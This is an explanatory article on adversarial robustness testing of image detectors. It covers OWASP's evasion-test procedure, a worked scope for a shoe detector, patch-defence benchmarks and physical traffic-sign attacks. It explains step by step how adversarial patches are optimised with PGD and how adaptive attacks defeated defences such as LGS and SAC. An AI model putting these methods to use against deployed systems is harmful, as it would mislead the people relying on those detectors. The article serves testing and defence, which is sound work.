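A white-box search, such as PGD, starts from inputs that the model handles correctly. OWASP AI Exchange advises trying both changes spread over the whole input and changes confined to one area, if an attacker could make them. Confined changes may have a higher limit or none. The tester should also start from inputs that belong to no class, such as photos without shoes for a shoe detector.

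A black-box search repeatedly changes the input in response to the model's outputs. The procedure's example is Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help. How well a search works depends on what the application reveals. Hiding confidence scores rules out searches such as SimBA, which changes one value at a time and uses the model's score to decide whether to keep the change. It does not rule out the HopSkipJump and boundary attacks, which need only the final label, according to the documentation of Dreadnode, a supplier of tools for attacking AI systems.

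A transfer search uses the white-box method on a surrogate model. A heuristic search needs only a guess about what might confuse the model, without optimisation. The procedure suggests checking whether the model mistakes a red balloon on a sidewalk for a stop sign, or whether rotating or scaling an image changes the result.

The tester keeps searching for as long as the relevant attacker would be able and willing to, so the attacker profile determines the length of the test as well as its methods. If it is unclear whether an attacker could use an input that the tester found, the tester checks that separately, for instance by making the object or by testing whether an existing filter blocks the input.

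The test fails if the tester finds a feasible input with unacceptable consequences. In some applications a single input can cause unacceptable harm, while in others it takes a series. After a failure, the developers add protection and repeat the test until it passes. The procedure also recommends testing ordinary inputs, since a new filter might stop the attack but also reject too many genuine customers' photos.

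### The horse-age example

The OWASP AI Exchange illustrates the procedure with a model that estimates a horse's age from a picture. The model is not public and the tester considers it very unlikely that anyone could steal it, so the tester skips the white-box search. A black-box search finds some pictures that produce wrong ages, but most are not feasible, and the feasible ones cause only harmless errors.

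The tester then considers a transfer attack. Nobody has published a model for a similar task, but a database of horse pictures with ages is available. The attacker profile includes an experienced machine-learning expert with several days to work on the attack, so the tester trains a surrogate on that database and runs PGD on it. Several of the resulting pictures fool the surrogate, and some of those also fool the target. One of them would cause unacceptable harm, so the model fails the test.

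The result depends on the database existing and on the assumed attacker having the time and skill to use it. The same model would have passed if the assumed attacker were an amateur with a free afternoon. Keeping the model's parameters secret did not protect it, because the attacker could obtain similar training data. Before running any attack, a developer can therefore learn something about the risk by checking which datasets and models for the same task are public.

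### A scope for the shopping assistant's detector

The same steps work for the imitation-shoe attacker from the shopping-assistant example. Suppose the detector has a class for each major shoe brand and runs on the shop's own server. The app shows customers the label but no confidence score. The manufacturer of an imitation wants the app to tell customers who photograph its shoe that it is a "Brand A" shoe. All the numbers below are invented.

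| Item | Scope of the test |
|---|---|
| Goal | The detector labels the imitation as Brand A |
| Access | A pattern printed on the shoe; the app's label for any uploaded photo; a public detector and the shop's catalogue photos for making a surrogate; no access to the parameters |
| Perturbation limit | The pattern covers at most 20% of the side of the shoe, in printable colours and without Brand A's name or logo; pixel values inside the pattern may change freely, and nothing else changes |
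| Effort | One engineer, 15 working days and $5,000 |
| Query budget | 20,000 photos, from ten accounts that each upload 200 photos a day for ten days |
| Unacceptable outcome | The assistant calls the printed shoe Brand A in at least 20 of 200 photos |
| Stopping rule | Stop when the time, money or query budget runs out; test all 12 printed patterns even if an early one succeeds |

Banning Brand A's logo keeps the test focused on evasion. A shoe with a copied logo is an ordinary counterfeit, and a detector that recognises the logo is working as designed.

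The unacceptable outcome is a rate because one wrong label inconveniences only one customer, and the manufacturer profits only if the error recurs. The shop has to choose the threshold before the test, or it may be tempted to adjust it to fit the result. The outcome is measured end to end, on the assistant's reply, so the tester should also record the detector's label for every photo to see how often the language model corrects it.

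Under the procedure, the tester can skip the white-box search because this attacker has no access to the parameters. If the shop later moved the detector to customers' phones, the access line would change and the tester would have to run that search.

The query budget makes a pure black-box attack difficult. Photographing 12 printed patterns 200 times each takes 2,400 queries, and 200 photos of the plain shoe bring the total to 2,600, leaving 17,400 for the search. A pattern on a shoe has to work from many angles, so the engineer might check each candidate on 50 simulated views, which allows 348 candidates. If an attack took 1,000 queries for a single view, 50 views would take 50,000, nearly three times the remaining budget.

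The transfer search is more promising. The engineer fine-tunes the public detector on the catalogue photos, runs PGD on it, averaging the loss over many simulated views, and prints the best patterns. For the heuristic search, the engineer might design a few patterns by hand in Brand A's usual colours.

The 200 photos of the plain imitation shoe are a control. If the assistant identifies that shoe as Brand A in 15 of them, then 20 misidentifications with the pattern are little evidence that the pattern has an effect. The 15 errors would still be a problem for the shop, because customers would be getting wrong answers without any attack.

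A separate feasibility test could cover what the simulation leaves out: whether the pattern survives printing on fabric, whether it still works on a dirty shoe, and whether the people who approve new listings would reject it.

### The AI Testing Guide

OWASP also publishes a catalogue of tests, the *AI Testing Guide* (2025). Version 1 came out on 26 November 2025 and describes itself as a standard for testing the trustworthiness of AI systems. It covers bias, invented facts and gradual loss of accuracy as well as security, and it calls for dedicated robustness tests that go well beyond ordinary functional ones.

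OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* contains 32 tests in four layers: 14 for the application, seven for the model, six for the infrastructure and five for the data. AITG-MOD-01, "Testing for Evasion Attacks", is the first of the model tests. Other model tests cover poisoned training sets, poisoning of a model in operation and robustness to new data. The infrastructure layer includes a test for supply-chain tampering.

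The three attackers in the shopping-assistant example therefore fall under different entries: the imitator under AITG-MOD-01, the seller with fake accounts under the poisoning tests, and the supplier of a tampered detector mainly under the supply-chain test. A team that works through the catalogue is less likely to miss one of them than a team that starts from the evasion procedure alone.

The horse-age procedure is more useful than the catalogue for deciding what a particular evasion test should include. The catalogue is meant for any technology, so a single evasion entry has to cover both a shoe detector and a spam filter. Neither a pixel limit nor a budget of 20,000 photos could suit both. A report that cites AITG-MOD-01 therefore also needs to give the attacker profile and the perturbation limit, or readers cannot compare its result with another team's.

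### Tools for detectors and recommenders

OWASP AI Exchange reviews open-source tools for running such searches. The three main ones for detectors are the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which began at IBM Research, Armory, which has users in defence and security, and Foolbox, which comes from academic researchers. The review gives the following coverage:

| Tool | Kinds of data | Object detection | Recommenders | Attacks covered | GitHub stars in 2024 |
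|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Text, images, audio, video, tables | Yes | Not listed | Evasion, model poisoning, model theft, privacy attacks | About 4,900 |
| Armory | Text, images, audio, video, tables | Yes | Not listed | Evasion, model poisoning, direct prompt injection | About 176 |
| Foolbox | Text, images | Yes | Not listed | Evasion | About 2,800 |

Armory comes closest to a test suite for defences. It works with ART, and its documentation includes tutorials on attacks and defences. A fourth tool, DeepSec, covers image classification but not object detection.

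A tool with a "yes" for object detection may not support the shop's particular detector, or be able to search for a printed pattern that works from 50 angles. The gap is larger for recommenders, since none of the three tools lists recommendation as a supported task. ART accepts tabular data, but the review does not list it as supporting attacks on training data, which the seller in the example would use.

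The popularity figures and the review's impressions of steady updates date from 2024, so they cannot show which tools still have active maintainers in October 2026. Even current star counts are a poor guide, because a project keeps its stars after its developers leave. Before choosing a tool, a team should check the date of the tool's latest release and run a known attack with the current version of the team's own software.

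Some details of the review also need checking. It names the MITRE Corporation as Armory's developer, but both repositories it links to belong to the twosixlabs account. One part of the Armory entry lists native support for Keras, but Keras is unticked in the table of frameworks.

The OWASP AI Exchange warns that evasion testing tools mostly contain published attacks, so a model that passes their tests may still be vulnerable to a new method.

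### What a pass or a fail leaves open

Under the procedure, a tester can stop after finding one feasible and harmful input. This is efficient if the only decision is whether to release the product, but it doesn't show how common the failures are. A detector that mislabels the shoe with one of the 12 printed patterns fails, and so does a detector that mislabels it with all 12. If the developers improve the second detector until it mislabels the shoe with only one pattern, it still fails, and the test result doesn't reflect the improvement.

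OWASP AI Exchange is stricter on this point in its guidance on AI agents. It asks for the steps to reproduce a finding and the rate at which it recurs, because language models can respond differently to the same input. A detector usually returns the same boxes for the same file, but each customer photo is different, so a rate is just as useful for detectors. The scope for the shopping assistant therefore requires all 12 patterns, which takes at most 2,400 queries.

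A pass is harder to interpret than a fail. If none of 200 photos produces the wrong label, the true rate $p$ may still be above zero. The largest rate that is compatible with this result at the usual 95% confidence level satisfies

$$(1-p)^{200} = 0.05,$$

which gives a $p$ of about 1.5%. Out of 10,000 customers' photos of the shoe, up to about 150 could still go wrong. Even this bound covers only the pattern tested, under similar conditions. It provides no information about a better pattern that the search missed.

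A search can also fail because the defence stops standard gradient methods from finding harmful inputs, even though those inputs still exist. PGD, for instance, can get stuck if the defence makes the gradient uninformative. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined such defences and used purpose-built attacks to circumvent seven of nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

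It is a warning sign when a black-box search succeeds more often than a white-box search with the same limit, since extra knowledge should not make an attacker weaker. A tester who follows the skip rule will never see this sign. The shop has its own detector's parameters, so it can run a white-box search with little effort. It makes sense to run one for diagnosis even when the attacker could not, and to base the pass or fail on the searches that fit the attacker profile.

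### Whether real attackers use such methods

Many practitioners doubt that attackers go to this much trouble. At a research seminar in July 2022, people from industry repeatedly remarked that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) followed up in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* by searching the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations.

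Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning model to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the model could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most of these pages differed from everything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found simple tricks that attackers have known for decades, with no sign that attackers had used gradients.

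This is good evidence that attackers can succeed without gradients, but weaker evidence that they never use them. The sample contained pages near the model's decision boundary, so it would have missed any attack that made the detector confidently classify a page as safe. The incident database also omits attacks that nobody noticed. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove whether attackers ever use gradients.

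Apruzzese and colleagues' other case studies concern how a whole application resists attack. Facebook's spam filter has four layers, and the upper ones are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that need many queries. Few events reach the bottom layer, where deep learning is most useful. The filter's response is also delayed and draws on several layers, so an attacker learns little from it. They conclude that an attacker profile should describe the system and not only the model. A tester who attacks the shopping assistant's detector with unlimited queries would ignore the shop's account limits.

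They also object to measuring an attacker's effort in queries alone. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Only three of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 gave a cost in money, and none counted human labour. The OWASP procedure avoids relying on queries alone by limiting effort in general, so the shopping-assistant scope limits days and money as well as photos.

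Researchers also use "black-box" inconsistently. One paper that Apruzzese and colleagues cite assumes the attacker has no data for training a surrogate, while another assumes the attacker already has trained models for the same task. In the horse-age example, the first attacker would have failed and the second might have succeeded within hours. Stating what the attacker can access, as the scope above does, avoids this ambiguity.

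One reply to the practitioners' argument is that testers can use gradients even if attackers don't. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used gradients to choose which values in a file to change. It argues that a real attacker could follow almost the same strategy by trying random changes and keeping the best. The harmful input exists either way, and gradients help the tester find it sooner. But this comparison rests on an assumption about attackers, not on observed attacks, and random trials might take more queries than the attacker profile allows.

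The argument has lasted longest in network intrusion detection, where models look for attacks in network traffic. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) both repeat that nobody has identified a real attacker who computes gradients. Both rely on Apruzzese and colleagues for this claim, so they add little independent evidence.

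The 2026 paper does give reasons specific to its field. Outsiders cannot see a deployed model's gradients, the system is not meant to answer their queries, and the features of network traffic depend on one another, so an attacker cannot change them freely. The shopping assistant, by contrast, answers anyone who uploads a photo, and a manufacturer can print nearly any pattern on a shoe. Outsiders cannot see its gradients either, but they can compute gradients on a surrogate model, as the horse-age example assumes.

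The cost of an attack may matter more than its feasibility. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who considers the optimisation cheap but engineering a tool to produce varied attacks expensive. If coding assistants have made that engineering cheaper since 2022, evidence from that year understates the present risk. Public tools such as ART also reduce the cost, although they help testers just as much.

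For the shopping assistant, the dispute is mainly a reason to reorder the searches. The procedure puts heuristic attacks last and lets the tester omit them after an earlier success. But they take the least effort to run and, judging by the phishing evidence, are the most likely to occur, so the engineer should try the hand-designed patterns on the first day and leave the surrogate for later. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) points out that attackers also have methods that involve no altered input. For example, the manufacturer of the imitation could put Brand A's name in the product description instead of attacking the detector.

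## A benchmark of patch attacks on object detectors

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, like the one on the imitation shoe, that an attacker can change without limit within a fixed area. Much of the research on patches is about hiding people from a detector. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 defences under the same conditions. Earlier studies had used different patches, settings and measures, so readers could not tell whether a defence with a higher score was better or had faced an easier attack.

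### How an attacker computes a patch

The attacker first chooses a loss that fits the goal. In a hiding attack, the loss is the detector's confidence in the real object, which the attacker tries to minimize. In an appearing attack, the attacker wants the detector to report an object that isn't there, so the loss falls as confidence in the false object rises.

Since cameras will see the patch from many positions, the attacker averages the loss over many photos and many ways of placing the patch in them. In slightly adapted notation, Zheng and colleagues describe the search as

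$$P^{*} = \arg\min_{P}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\left[L(f(A(x,P,t)),y)\right] + \lambda L_{tv}(P)$$

$P$ is the patch, $x$ a photo, $y$ its correct labels and $f$ the detector. The function $A$ pastes the patch into the photo after a random transformation $t$, which can change the patch's position, size, angle and brightness. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over photos and transformations. The last term adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so a larger $\lambda$ gives a smoother patch. Attackers who plan to print the patch often add a penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

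The averaging affects which patch the search selects. Suppose patch A lowers the confidence in a shoe to 0.05 from the front but only to 0.90 from the side, while patch B lowers it to 0.30 and 0.35. The averages are 0.475 and 0.325, so the search selects B. If the app ignores boxes below 0.4, B hides the shoe from both angles, while A hides it only from the front.

The search repeats four steps:

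1. Take a few photos and draw a random transformation for each.
2. Paste the patch into the photos and run the detector.
3. Compute the average loss $\bar{L}$, including the smoothness term, and its gradient for every pixel of the patch.
4. Move each of those pixels a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss, keeping its value between 0 and 1.

As a formula, the update is

$$P^{k+1} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(P^{k} - \alpha\,\text{sgn}(\nabla_{P^k}\bar{L})\right)$$

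This attack is PGD confined to the patch. In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) took 200 steps of 0.01, enough for a pixel to go from black to white and back. They computed a separate patch for each photo and position, which gives a stronger attack than a single patch that has to work for all of them.

A hiding attack often uses the highest confidence of any box in the photo as its loss. Once the search has lowered that box's confidence below another's, the next steps lower the other box's confidence. The attack therefore also lowers the confidence of overlapping boxes that non-maximum suppression would otherwise keep.

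Attackers without access to gradients can use the detector's confidence scores to search for a patch. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes such a search, which chooses the patch's texture, placement and size together within a fixed number of queries.

### Small changes spread over the whole image

A whole-image attack can change every pixel, but only slightly. With the common limit of 8/255, an attacker can move each of the 1.2 million values in a 640 by 640 photo by up to about 0.03. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels contains 30,000 values, or 2.4% of the photo, but the attacker can set each one freely. The manufacturer of the imitation shoe can use only the patch because it cannot edit the customer's file.

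DetecBench, the detector half of *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), applies whole-image attacks to 61 detectors. It runs PGD and a similar method called BIM, usually for 20 steps, and uses a detector's lowest mAP under any of the attacks as its reliability score. Detectors with a higher mAP on ordinary photos also handled noise, blur and fog better, but they did not consistently withstand attacks better. A shop therefore cannot choose a robust detector from the usual accuracy rankings. Detectors that use a transformer to extract image features had only a slight advantage under attack.

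DetecBench uses general-purpose attacks so that it can treat every detector alike, but the paper warns that these may miss weaknesses specific to detection. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (Pham, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) uses a more specific attack, which adds faint noise only inside the boxes the detector has drawn. The attack stops once it has changed the image by a set amount or reached a set success rate. Its best component-level success rates were 100% white-box and 98% black-box.

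### The patches, detectors and defences

Zheng and colleagues used 13 attack methods. They ran eight on all 11 detectors, producing 88 patches, and the other five on one or two detectors each, producing six more. Each of the 94 patches appears in 1,000 images, for a total of 94,000 images. The photos come from COCO, a general collection with 80 object classes, and INRIA-Person, a set of pedestrian photos. For hiding attacks, every person in a photo wears the patch.

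The attacker knows the detector's parameters but, in the main test, does not know the defence. Zheng and colleagues report four measures: the AP of the class "person" at an IoU of 0.5, the attack success rate, the processing time, and how closely the area a defence covers matches the real patch.

Nine of the defences are empirical, meaning experiments are the only evidence that they work. They look for the patch and cover it before the photo reaches the detector. The table gives their results against hiding attacks, with AP multiplied by 100. The figures for photos without a patch come from the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025).

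| Defence | What it looks for | AP, no patch | Mean AP, attacked | Lowest AP, attacked | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.7 | 30.7 | – | – |
| NutNet | Areas a generative model cannot reproduce | 89.4 | 76.5 | 55.8 | 0.07 s |
| PAD | Areas unlike their surroundings | 91.4 | 76.1 | 41.0 | 32 s |
| NAPGuard | Patches, with a trained detector | 92.7 | 75.9 | 46.9 | 0.46 s |
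| LGS | Sharp changes between pixels | 86.6 | 71.6 | 29.6 | 0.83 s |
| Adyolo | Patches, as an extra class | 92.7 | 63.1 | 26.6 | 0.06 s |
| SAC | Patch pixels, with a trained network | 92.7 | 60.9 | 20.6 | 0.04 s |
| Jedi | Areas with high entropy | 87.9 | 58.9 | 19.0 | 3.4 s |
| Zmask | Unusually strong activity in the network | 91.0 | 56.7 | 6.4 | 0.42 s |
| DIFFender | Differences found by a diffusion model | 86.6 | 56.2 | 12.0 | 12 s |

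The top three defences have almost the same mean, but their worst results differ by up to 15 points. PAD also takes about half a minute per photo, which is far too slow for a shopping app.

The undefended mean of 30.7 doesn't match the separate undefended figures that Zheng and colleagues give for five of the eight main attacks: 36.6, 44.4, 33.9, 73.5 and 71.2. Even if the other three attacks had reduced AP to zero, the mean of all eight would be 32.4. The two sets of figures probably cover different attacks or images, so the table is a better guide to how the defences rank than to how much each one helps.

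The other two defences are certified, meaning they come with a proof that holds if the attack meets certain assumptions, such as a maximum number and size of patches. With one patch per person on the detector YOLOv3, they reached APs of 68.5 and 69.2, compared with 87.4 for NutNet. The computation required by one of them, ObjectSeeker, grows exponentially with the number of patches.

There is much less evidence on appearing attacks. Zheng and colleagues pasted a single patch, computed on YOLOv2 to be detected as a person, into photos without people. PAD and NutNet stopped it on all six detectors tested, but on SSD, five of the nine defences made the false detections worse. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the attacker's goal is not the main factor in how well a defence works, but one patch is not enough evidence to show this for appearing attacks in general.

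They also printed 30 patches and photographed them with a phone, collecting 540 frames. The attacks weakened with distance, and the defences did worst when the camera was within about 30 degrees of head-on. PAD did worse than many of the other defences because it often mistook people for patches and covered them.

### Natural-looking patches

Two of the attacks, GNAP and DM-NAP, produce patches that look like a picture of a dog. Most defences barely helped against them. Zheng and colleagues measured little difference in the amount of fine detail between natural-looking patches and others, although earlier researchers had suggested that the fine detail in natural-looking patches blends in with the surroundings.

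They then compared the patches using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much two sets of images differ in the features that a neural network extracts. Most of the abstract patches resembled one another, while the natural-looking ones differed more from them. Zheng and colleagues conclude that defences learn what the patches in their training data look like and miss patches that look different. An abstract patch computed on YOLOv2 supports this explanation, because it was also unlike the other abstract patches and also got past NAPGuard and Adyolo.

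The raw gains exaggerate how much better the defenses work against abstract patches, because natural-looking patches do less damage. PAD raised AP by 37.0 points against T-SEA, an abstract patch, and by 13.4 against DM-NAP, a natural-looking one. But T-SEA had lowered AP by about 56 points and DM-NAP by about 21, so PAD recovered 66% of the loss against T-SEA and 62% against DM-NAP. SAC's results fit the explanation better than PAD's, since it recovered about 22% of the loss against T-SEA and almost none against either natural-looking patch.

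Retraining SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard on the new dataset raised AP by an average of 15.09 points across 21 combinations of defence and attack. Excluding SAC against the AdvCloak patch, where AP rose from 4.17 to 71.29, the average gain is about 12.5 points. AdvCloak was not in the training data, so SAC's improvement extended to an unfamiliar patch, but Adyolo's AP against the same patch rose only from 18.29 to 22.36.

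### Why locating the patch is a poor measure

Some earlier studies judged a defence by how accurately it located the patch. NAPGuard was clearly the best of the nine defences by that measure. NutNet was only average at locating patches, but attacks against it had the lowest success rate.

The location measure is an IoU counted in pixels:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{patch pixels covered}}{\text{patch pixels covered} + \text{patch pixels missed} + \text{background pixels covered}}$$

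IoU gives missed patch pixels and wrongly covered background the same weight, although their effects on the detector can be very different. Suppose a patch has 1,000 pixels. One defence covers all of them and 3,000 pixels of the wall behind it, for an IoU of 0.25. Another covers 600 patch pixels and nothing else, which leaves 400 adversarial pixels in the photo but gives a higher IoU of 0.6.

PAD tends to cover too much and SAC too little. Against T-SEA patches, their IoU was almost the same, at 0.24 for PAD and 0.21 for SAC, but AP was 73.6 with PAD and 48.8 with SAC.

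The AP of the attacked object reflects both problems, since it falls if the patch still works or if the defence covers the person. Zheng and colleagues found that this AP agreed closely with how well a defence stopped attacks. Some agreement is expected, because AP and the attack success rate both come from the detector's output for people. In practice, a team cannot save time by checking only whether its defence finds patches.

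### A defence that failed against an adaptive attack

Local gradients smoothing (LGS) looks for areas where pixel values change sharply, as they do in most computed patches, and smooths them. Liu and colleagues tested LGS and several other defences on COCO photos with the Faster R-CNN detector. Their standard attack targeted only the detector, while their adaptive attack also targeted the defence. The table gives mAP for patches of 100 by 100 pixels.

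| Defence | No patch | Standard attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| LGS | 42.7 | 35.2 | 15.9 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
| SAC | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |

LGS recovered 20.8 of the 34.6 points that the patch had removed in the standard attack, but only 1.5 points against the adaptive attack. It also lowered accuracy by 6.3 points on photos without a patch, so a shop facing an attacker who knew about LGS would lose noticeable accuracy and get almost no protection.

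The adaptive attack needed only a small change to the search. At each step, the attacker runs the photo through LGS before the detector, so the loss reflects the smoothed photo. Calculating a useful gradient through the smoothing is difficult, so the attacker computes the gradient as if LGS left the photo unchanged. This approximation is crude, but it produced patches that survive the smoothing.

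Liu and colleagues developed SAC, a defence that marks the pixels that look like part of a patch and then extends the marked area to a full square. It had seemed to withstand adaptive attacks, but Zheng and colleagues repeated the original adaptive attack and easily bypassed the defence. However, they put a patch on every person and used other detectors, whereas Liu and colleagues had placed one square patch at random in each photo and trained SAC on similar squares. Retraining greatly improved SAC's performance against AdvCloak, which suggests that its original training data was too narrow.

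PAD remained relatively robust in the benchmark, but it may have faced a weaker attack. Zheng and colleagues could not compute gradients through the large segmentation model that PAD depends on, so they made the patch resemble its surroundings instead. DIFFender's resistance is open to similar doubt. It makes random choices that complicate the search for an effective patch, but an attacker can average over those choices, as they do over viewing angles.

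Zmask and Jedi should, in principle, better withstand attacks designed to evade them because they detect properties that a patch seems to need in order to work. An attacker who removes those properties also weakens the patch. However, both were among the least effective defences against ordinary attacks.

### How a weak attack makes a defence look strong

Under the GNAP attack, which uses natural-looking patches, the AP for "person" was 73.5 both with SAC and without any defence. SAC therefore had no effect, and the score was high because the attack was weak. Under T-SEA, the AP with SAC was 48.8, so comparing only the scores with SAC could wrongly suggest that it works well against natural-looking patches.

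Stopping a search too early has the same effect. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu, 2024) tested the detector DETR against whole-image changes. Its AP, averaged over COCO's classes, was 0.420 on clean photos. The single-step gradient-sign method with a limit of 0.05 reduced it to 0.293, while ten steps of PGD with a limit of 10/255, or about 0.04, reduced it to 0.095. A developer who added a useless filter and ran only the single-step attack could report that the detector kept 70% of its accuracy, although it would keep only 23% under PGD.

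Testers can guard against both mistakes by always reporting results with and without the defence side by side, and by checking whether more steps make the attack stronger.

### Choosing between AP, mAP and the attack success rate

Averaging over classes can hide an attack almost completely. Suppose a detector has 80 classes, with an AP of 60 for "person" and 45 for each of the others. Its mAP is then

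$$\frac{60 + 79 \times 45}{80} \approx 45.19$$

A patch that hides people lowers the AP of "person" by 50 points, to 10, and doesn't change the AP of the other classes. The mAP falls by only $50/80 = 0.625$ points, to about 44.56, even though the detector now misses most people. In some of the COCO tests by Liu and colleagues, the random position of the patch alone caused a standard deviation of 1 point or more in mAP, so a drop of this size could be mistaken for random variation. mAP suits their attack because it targeted every object in the photo. For an attack on one class, the tester should report that class's AP.

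AP can also miss a successful attack, because it depends on the order of the confidence scores and not on their size. If a patch lowers the confidence of every shoe from 0.9 to 0.45, and no wrong box scores above 0.45, AP stays the same. But if the app ignores boxes below 0.5, it misses every shoe, and the component-level attack success rate is 100%. This rate is therefore the better measure of an attack's effect on a particular product, provided that the tester uses that product's threshold.

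The attack success rate needs an exact definition of success. Liu and colleagues also tested photos of printed patches designed to create false objects. They counted an attack as successful if the detector returned a box with the patch's target class, a confidence above 0.30 and an IoU of at least 0.10 with the patch. SAC reduced the component-level rate from 7.97% to 2.17%, or from 11 of the 138 photos to three. A slightly different threshold could have changed either figure.

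A sensible report on the shopping assistant would use the AP of the attacked class to compare detectors, the attack success rate at the app's threshold to judge the risk, and mAP only to show whether a defence harms the other classes.

### Evidence on current detectors

Eight of the benchmark's detectors are one-stage models, which find and classify objects in a single pass: SSD, CenterNet, RetinaNet and five versions of YOLO. Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN are two-stage models, which first propose regions and then classify them. The last detector, DDETR, is a detection transformer, which relates all parts of the image to one another before it predicts boxes. It had the lowest undefended AP, at 4.6.

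*AntiStyler* (2026) reports newer results, which include RT-DETRv2 (a more recent detection transformer) and YOLO11. The paper presents a defence of the same name that removes visual patterns typical of patches. The table gives AP on INRIA-Person for one T-SEA patch and one natural-looking patch, with and without the defence.

| Detector | No patch or defence | T-SEA, no defence | T-SEA, AntiStyler | Natural-looking, no defence | Natural-looking, AntiStyler |
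|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETRv2 | 94.8 | 38.9 | 89.8 | 49.9 | 52.6 |
| DETR | 91.8 | 23.3 | 90.0 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
| YOLO11 | 85.4 | 54.0 | 64.3 | 36.0 | 33.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.9 | 17.6 | 94.9 | 53.1 | 57.3 |
| YOLOv4 | 77.9 | 0.6 | 30.1 | 31.0 | 36.6 |

Current detectors are still vulnerable, since each patch lowered the AP of both newer models, RT-DETRv2 and YOLO11, by at least 30 points. Their higher scores against T-SEA do not prove that they are more robust than older models, because the patches came from earlier papers and the attackers had probably not optimised them for these two detectors. AntiStyler did little against the natural-looking patch and made the result worse for DETR and YOLO11, which agrees with Zheng and colleagues' finding that such patches are hard to defend against.

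The ranking of the defences varies more between studies. In the benchmark, NutNet beat SAC by 18 points on Faster R-CNN. *AntiStyler* tested the same type of detector on COCO photos and found SAC slightly ahead of NutNet under all three attacks. A team choosing a defence should repeat the comparison on its own photos.

Patches and perturbations also differ in how well they transfer between families of detector. Nazeri and colleagues measured transfer as the target's AP loss divided by the surrogate's. For PGD attacks prepared on DETR, the ratio was above 100% on three of its close relatives but only 55% on Faster R-CNN. An attacker who knows the family of the shop's detector can therefore choose a much better surrogate. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tested seven detectors and found a similar pattern. Scores were extremely low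 when the attacked detector had the same architecture as the one used to compute the patch.

Patches are also only one kind of physical attack. *PBCAT* (2025), a paper on training more robust detectors, calls them the simplest kind and notes that most defences are designed only for them. Other attacks use a texture that can cover a whole garment, and a defence designed to detect a small square may miss it.

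### What to decide before the test

The tester should name the attacked class first, because it determines which AP to report. The imitation shoe involves two such classes, its own label and Brand A.

The imitator wants the detector to mislabel a real shoe as Brand A, which is neither a hiding nor an appearing attack. The loss has to both lower the confidence in the correct label and raise the confidence in Brand A. The success rates for hiding pedestrians can't be used to predict how often this would work.

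In the tests by Liu and colleagues, increasing the side of the square patch from 75 to 125 pixels halved the undefended detector's mAP, from 19.8 to 9.9. Customers photograph shoes from different distances, so a shoe's size in pixels varies. The tester should therefore state the patch size as a share of the object, as in the limit of 20% of the shoe's side.

Placement includes the number of patches and whether they cover the object or lie beside it. A patch on the object also hides part of it, so any sticker might make a detector miss a shoe. *AntiStyler* controls for this by replacing the patch with a black area of the same size and excluding photos in which the patch had no effect beyond blocking the view. For the imitation shoe, the 200 photos of the plain shoe cannot serve as this control, so the tester would need another set with a plain dark panel in place of the pattern.

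Finally, the tester has to state what the attacker knows about the defence. *AntiStyler* distinguishes three levels. At the lowest, the attacker only makes the patch smoother, hoping to avoid detection. At the next, they include the defence's main model in the search, and at the highest, every step of the defence. If the shop uses a published defence, the attacker can download it and include every step in the search, even if the detector is secret.

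## Traffic-sign attacks tried on commercial cars

Patch benchmarks usually measure success per photo. A car driving towards a stop sign takes many photos of it, and its software can combine them, so the success rate per photo does not show how often the car will miss the sign. Wang, Xie and colleagues tried published attacks on four commercially available car models in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in early 2025. The attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack tested.

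All four cars have traffic sign recognition (TSR), which uses a neural network to find road signs in camera images and displays them to the driver. Earlier researchers almost always attacked academic detectors. The few who included a real car used only one car model, sometimes without naming it.

### The stickers, the cars and the measure

Wang and colleagues tested three published hiding attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, using stickers on real signs. The newest attack dates from 2022. The three were the only hiding attacks on physical signs that had already transferred to black-box detectors, so they had the best chance of working on a car.

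The researchers prepared each attack on two surrogate detectors, the one-stage YOLOv5 and the two-stage Faster R-CNN. The attacks targeted a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign. The researchers also checked that they had reproduced the attacks correctly, because the failure of a badly copied sticker would not show that a car resists the attack.

The researchers tested outdoors on sunny afternoons between 1 pm and 4 pm and used a light meter to keep the lighting similar. They counted an attack as successful if the car did not display the sign correctly, and calculated the share of successes over repeated runs. This measure requires no access to the car's software and captures what the driver sees, but it doesn't show which part of the system stopped an attack.

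Wang and colleagues tested four car models but published a list of five to conceal which four they had used. They estimate that the tested systems account for at least 33.2% of the commercial traffic-sign recognition (TSR) systems sold in the United States in 2023.
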